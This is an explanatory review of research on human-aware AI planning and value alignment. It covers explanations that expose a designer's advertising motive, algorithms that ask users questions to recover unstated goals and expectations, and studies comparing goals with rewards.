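In a dissertation at Colorado State, Turgay Caglar applied searches over possible models to several new problems. In one project, an assistant watches a person work, estimates whether the person's mistaken beliefs will make their plan fail, and finds the smallest set of facts that would prevent the failure. Many changes to a planning model can satisfy the same formal requirement, so another project used language models to choose changes that would be plausible in the real world.

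Caglar also looked at the person who designed the robot or its surroundings. In the main example, a designer wants people to see advertisements. The designer turns the robot to the left and places boxes so that the robot is too wide for the direct route and its best route goes past the advertisements. An ordinary explanation would be that the robot is wide and the gap is narrow, which is true but leaves out why the gap is there.

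Caglar's method adds enough facts to the explanation for the user to see that every best plan in the current layout serves the designer's goal. It also identifies something the designer could have arranged differently so that at least one best plan would not. The program can't discover a hidden motive by itself, so it needs a guess about the designer's goal. It also needs a list of the things the designer could have changed.

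To test the idea, Caglar recruited 120 people and divided them into three groups of 40. The first group got no explanations, the second got explanations of the robot's choice, and the third got explanations of both the robot's choice and the designer's. In each of six scenarios, the robot recommended a route past advertisements, and participants accepted it or chose another. Each advertisement added a few seconds to the video that followed. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so they earned more per hour if they avoided advertisements.

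The third group trusted the designer most, scoring 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for those who got only robot explanations and 0.65 for those who got none. It also trusted the robot most, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.76 and 0.74, although the difference from the robot-explanation group was not quite statistically significant. The two groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with them.

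Knowing about the designer's goal made people more likely to go along with it. In scenarios with two routes, people in the robot-explanation group chose to avoid the advertisements 56 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent in the group that also heard about the designer. In scenarios with a third route that the robot couldn't use, the figures were 35 and 9 per cent.

Participants' comments suggest a reason why disclosing the commercial motive did not help people resist it in this study. Some took the designer's goal as an instruction, and one worried that by avoiding the advertisements "you might be failing the brief". Caglar concludes that a delay of a few seconds was too small to set people against the designer. The official task was only to get the robot to its destination safely, so people who watched the advertisements weren't making a mistake.

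### Explanations that users can act on

An explanation of why the robot rejected a plan may not tell the user how to make that plan possible. Planning researchers use "excuse" for a change to the robot or its surroundings that would make the plan possible. Caglar gives the example of a robot that takes a longer route because door B is locked and the corridor behind it is dark. The explanation is that door B is locked and the robot can't open locked doors, while the excuse is that the robot could have taken the shorter route if the door had been unlocked and the lights had been on.

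If the robot just gave both, the user would still wonder why the lights mattered, so the combined version adds that the robot can't move in the dark. Formally, once the user has heard the explanation, the proposed changes must make her plan optimal in both her corrected model and the robot's. No such combination exists if the necessary changes aren't possible.

In a second study, 90 people watched videos of a robot arranging blocks and read its answers to questions about what it had done. Twenty-nine participants saw only excuses, 31 saw only explanations and 30 saw the combined version. The scores below also run from 0 to 1.

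| Measure | Excuse | Explanation | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to get the desired behaviour | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 | Combined version better than both |
| Clarity | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | Combined version better than excuses only |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 | No significant difference |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | No significant difference |
| Workload | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 | No significant difference |

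Caglar had predicted that the combined version would also increase satisfaction and trust, but the study didn't support this. It found no difference in workload, as predicted, although a study of this size could easily miss a small one. The strongest result, on knowing how to get the desired behaviour, comes from people's ratings of their own understanding. They never had to make the changes needed to get the robot to do the task their way, which would have been a more direct test.

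## Value alignment as a problem of mistaken expectations

The explanation methods assume that the robot is pursuing the right goal and that the user just needs to see why its plan makes sense. Sreedharan's work on value alignment instead addresses cases where users' instructions don't match what they want. In a workshop paper, *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI* (2022), he and Kambhampati argued that most proposed solutions either sideline the human or make unrealistic assumptions about how people deal with AI systems.

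In *Human-Aware AI* (2023), a talk in AAAI's series for new faculty, Sreedharan compared the gap between AI systems and their users to the "double empathy problem". This psychological theory holds that autistic people's difficulties in communication come partly from differences between their style and that of non-autistic people. Sreedharan thought the gap was wider with AI, since users may be working with "a truly alien intelligence". He proposed that the next step was to use human-aware AI to study how people advise AI systems, including value alignment.

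An *AI Magazine* article of the same title (2023) explains the argument with an example. Someone asks a robot for a cup of tea. The tea bags she likes are on a shelf beside the robot and a cheaper kind is in the next room, so she sees no need to say which to use. But the robot can't reach the shelf without help, so it makes the tea with the cheap ones. Her request would have worked if the robot had been able to reach the shelf, as she assumed.

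Much research on alignment attributes misstated objectives to the difficulty of writing reward functions, which give an agent numerical scores for its actions or the states it reaches. Sreedharan's central claim is that mistaken expectations are a more basic cause. People choose an objective by predicting what the agent will do with it, and they may predict wrongly because they misunderstand the agent or can't work out all the consequences. A simpler way of writing objectives wouldn't fix either problem.

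He describes alignment as the inverse of explanation. An explanation changes the user's expectations to fit the robot's plan, whereas an aligned robot works out what outcome she expected and looks for a plan that achieves it, even if the actions differ from those she imagined. For example, a robot that can't take the tea bags from the shelf can ask someone to pass them down. A robot behaving explicably, by contrast, takes the goal as given and tries to match the actions she expects.

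According to the article, methods are lacking for misalignment that comes from gaps in inference or vocabulary. For instance, if the robot can't tell good tea bags from bad ones, the user can't get the good ones even by asking for them. Sreedharan has kept working within the same framework, and his publication list includes the 2025 conference paper *Using Human-Aware AI as a Framework to Achieve Intent Alignment*.

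### Goal alignment

Malek Mechergui and Sreedharan, both at Colorado State, turned the idea into an algorithm. They released *Goal Alignment* as a preprint in 2023 and presented a revised version at AAAI in 2024. They deliberately used a simple setting, in which every action has a predictable result and a goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. If objectives still go wrong in this setting, complicated reward functions can't be the only reason.

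The user states a goal G, but her true goal G\* may contain further facts. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves everything in G but not everything in G\*. In the paper's version of the tea example, G contains only "tea is made", and the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan.

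The robot can still learn about the user's true goal by simulating the plan in her mental model to obtain S, the situation she expects at the end. In S, the tea is made from good leaves, but the robot has also used the ladder. Her true goal must include everything in G and nothing outside S.

Asking her whether tea is all she wants wouldn't help, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going differently. She would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, but she could easily answer if the robot asked whether she would mind tea without it. The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time:

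1. If it can't achieve G, it reports that no plan exists. If it can achieve everything in S, it does so without asking anything.
2. Otherwise it asks about the fact whose answer is likely to be most useful.
3. If she says the fact matters, the robot adds it to the goal, and stops if the goal has become impossible.
4. If she says it doesn't matter, the robot drops it. It then checks whether it can achieve all the remaining facts together, including those it hasn't asked about. If so, it carries out that plan, and if not, it asks another question.

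To choose a question, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

p(f) ∝ e^(−β × |C(π) − C(f)|)

C(π) is the cost of the plan she suggested, and C(f) is the lowest cost, in her model, of achieving the stated goal together with f. The number β represents how reliably she chooses low-cost plans. Fetching a ladder is a lot of trouble if any tea would do but reasonable for good tea, so the robot assigns the good leaves a high probability. It combines this probability with an estimate of how much each answer would help settle whether the true goal is achievable. In the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average.

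Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each goal and made the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. A program that knew the true goal answered the robot's questions. In 13 problems the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve everything the user expected. But one rover problem took an average of 29 questions out of a possible 55, which few real users would put up with. In block-stacking problems, the algorithm saved at most about one question.

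### Expectation alignment

In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mechergui and Sreedharan moved on to rewards and to actions with uncertain results. They also gave objective misspecification a formal definition, which they thought the field lacked.

The definition starts from the user's expectations about which states the agent will visit. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. The number limits the states' occupancy frequency, which measures how often the agent visits them and gives less weight to later visits. For example, "Never enter the wet corridor" becomes a frequency equal to 0.

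A user is satisfied with a reward if, according to her own model, every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model violates any of her expectations. She can therefore be satisfied with a misspecified reward. The agent should look for a policy that meets her expectations in its own model, or recognise that none exists.

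She hasn't stated those expectations, so the agent has to infer them from the reward. The algorithm covers two kinds, states to visit and states to avoid, and assumes that the agent knows her model and that she expects it to act optimally. Every policy that is optimal in her model must therefore visit all the states she wants visited and none that she wants avoided. So she can't want a state avoided if any optimal policy visits it, or want it visited if any optimal policy misses it.

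Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, can check this for each state. The variable x(s, a) is the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × T(s′, a′, s)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, T is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s, and γ is the discount on later visits. In words, the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another one. The total reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), where r is the stated reward.

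The program first finds the highest possible total in the user's model and then considers only policies that reach it. For each state, it looks for the policy that visits that state most. If even this policy never visits it, the program adds the state to a list of those she might want avoided. The program also looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there isn't one, it adds the state to a list of those she might want visited.

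These lists include too much. In a grid, every cell off the best routes ends up on the "avoid" list, whether or not she cares about it. A final linear program therefore looks for a policy in the agent's own model that respects both lists, and identifies the states that stand in the way. The agent asks about those, updates the lists and tries again. (As published, the constraint for states to visit requires a frequency of at least zero, which any policy satisfies, so a working version needs a small positive minimum.)

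Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five kinds of grid world, again with a program giving the answers. They compared it with an existing method for asking users about side effects, which solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, and with a modified form of inverse reward design. These are the average results for the largest grids:

| Task | What the user gets wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
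|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrains are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The new method violated no expectations, but its assumptions guarantee that, since it knows the user's model and gets truthful answers.

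### Is there a true reward to find?

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, treats the stated reward as evidence about the true reward a person has in mind. The table shows a weaker version of the method. Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the computationally demanding step of estimating how probable different true rewards are, and instead rewarded every state on the "visit" list and penalised every state on the "avoid" list. Their version also couldn't ask questions. The comparison is stronger evidence that asking questions helps than that inverse reward design works poorly.

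Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue on theoretical grounds that it makes no sense to look for a single true reward. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has confused the two. Any reward she would accept makes the agent press the unsafe one. But her expectation that the agent will end up safe applies equally well in both models.

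The example depends on what she is allowed to reward. In the paper's formal setting, a reward is for taking an action in a state, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so she can only reward one switch or the other. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work in both her model and the agent's. The paper's experiments do use rewards for states.

The objection therefore rules out less than it seems to, but there is a more practical argument for modelling the user's beliefs. She has no reason to penalise a state that she thinks the agent will never enter, so her reward is the same whether she would hate the agent to go there or wouldn't mind. Knowing what she believes about the agent at least shows which missing penalties could have this explanation.

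### Are goals easier to state than rewards?

The two *Goal Alignment* papers asserted that people would find goals much easier to specify than rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this claim in *Goals vs. Rewards*, which followed a paper with nearly the same title at that year's human-robot interaction conference. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, or a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They tried to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they chose the facts that had to be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

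| Study | Attempts with each method | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that showed when facts stopped being true, 5 people | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts alone, 15 people | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Including such a fact in a goal makes the goal impossible to achieve, but a reward can include points for intermediate steps. Once the videos made the changes clearer, the two methods performed about equally well. Another 15 people had to pick the behaviour that a given objective would produce, and they were right more than 90 per cent of the time with both methods.

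People still preferred goals. In the main study, 87 per cent found goals easier to specify than rewards, and specifying them took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards. But the studies found no evidence that people specify goals more accurately, and Rani and colleagues cite Sreedharan's own work with Mechergui as an example of research that assumes they do.

The finding fits his broader claim that the reward format isn't the only source of error. It doesn't test whether false beliefs about a robot are another source, because participants had just watched the robot do what they needed to ask for. It also raises a problem for the goal alignment algorithm, which relies on correct answers about individual facts. A user who thinks the ladder is part of making the tea might say that the robot has to use it. The robot would then determine that no acceptable plan exists and stop.

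### When the user's beliefs are uncertain

Both algorithms also require an exact model of the user's beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan present this as an assumption for later work to relax, and point to existing methods for learning people's beliefs from their behaviour. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption by giving the robot a set of possible user models. Sreedharan is the last of the paper's four authors.

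Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. He doesn't know the city has a metro, so he expects to cross the river and pass through the centre, and he may be looking forward to both. In his model these are bottleneck states, which every successful route has to pass through. He has no reason to request what he thinks is unavoidable, but the metro route would skip both.

The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models the user might have and works out which ones it can visit together on the way to the goal. If it can't visit them all, it asks the user which ones matter. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should first ask about any bottlenecks it can't reach at all, because it needs those answers to determine whether the task is possible. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities, so the number of cases to check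 is finite even when the set of models is infinite.

On 4 × 4 grids, the method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 8 × 8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but took more than five minutes to run. Each setting had only three trials, and user studies had not yet been done.

The robot still needs a reasonably short list of models. Tulli and colleagues point out that the list could include every possible model, but then the robot would have to treat nearly every state as something the user might want, because almost any state is a bottleneck in some possible model. The method is most useful when someone already has a fair idea of what the user might believe.

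### Language models and conflicting expectations

The largest grid in these experiments has 144 cells, and the expectation alignment method runs two linear programs for each cell before the first question. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that the same problems arise in more complex settings. That is plausible for AI agents based on language models, since people also leave out what they take for granted when they give instructions in ordinary language.

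The algorithms are harder to transfer to language-model agents than the idea is. They need a list of possible states, a description of what every action does, and an agent that reliably carries out the best plan for its objective. A language-model agent usually meets none of these requirements. Using ordinary language doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Rani and colleagues note, the model still has to translate a request into some kind of objective, and the request may not contain enough information. Tulli and colleagues suggest that language models could also help by supplying information about what users know and prefer.

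The framework represents one person with one set of expectations. If two people's expectations conflicted, the agent could find that no policy satisfies both, but it would have no rule for choosing between them. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the choice of which values a system should have as a separate problem. In the impact statement of *Expectation Alignment*, they say they only want systems to do what users intend and don't judge whether those intentions fit society's values. An agent aligned in this sense would also do what a malicious user intends.

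The formal definitions also assume that the user's expectations exist before she states an objective. For people who haven't made up their minds, the *AI Magazine* article outlines a back-and-forth process. The robot proposes a course of action and explains it, and the user can then revise her beliefs and her objective. If the robot sees an opportunity she has overlooked, it tells her and pursues it only if she changes her expectations. Sreedharan calls developing such techniques an open challenge. One difficulty is that the robot's explanations would influence the expectations it is supposed to satisfy. In Caglar's study, for example, people were more willing to sit through advertisements once they knew the designer wanted them to.

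In his article, Sreedharan notes that researchers often discuss value alignment in connection with existential risk, but says he chose the tea example partly to "side-step any sensationalistic discussions". He thinks the problem matters in every interaction between people and AI, not only those involving "civilization-ending doomsday devices". The impact statement adds that ways to detect misspecified objectives are important as AI systems become more powerful.
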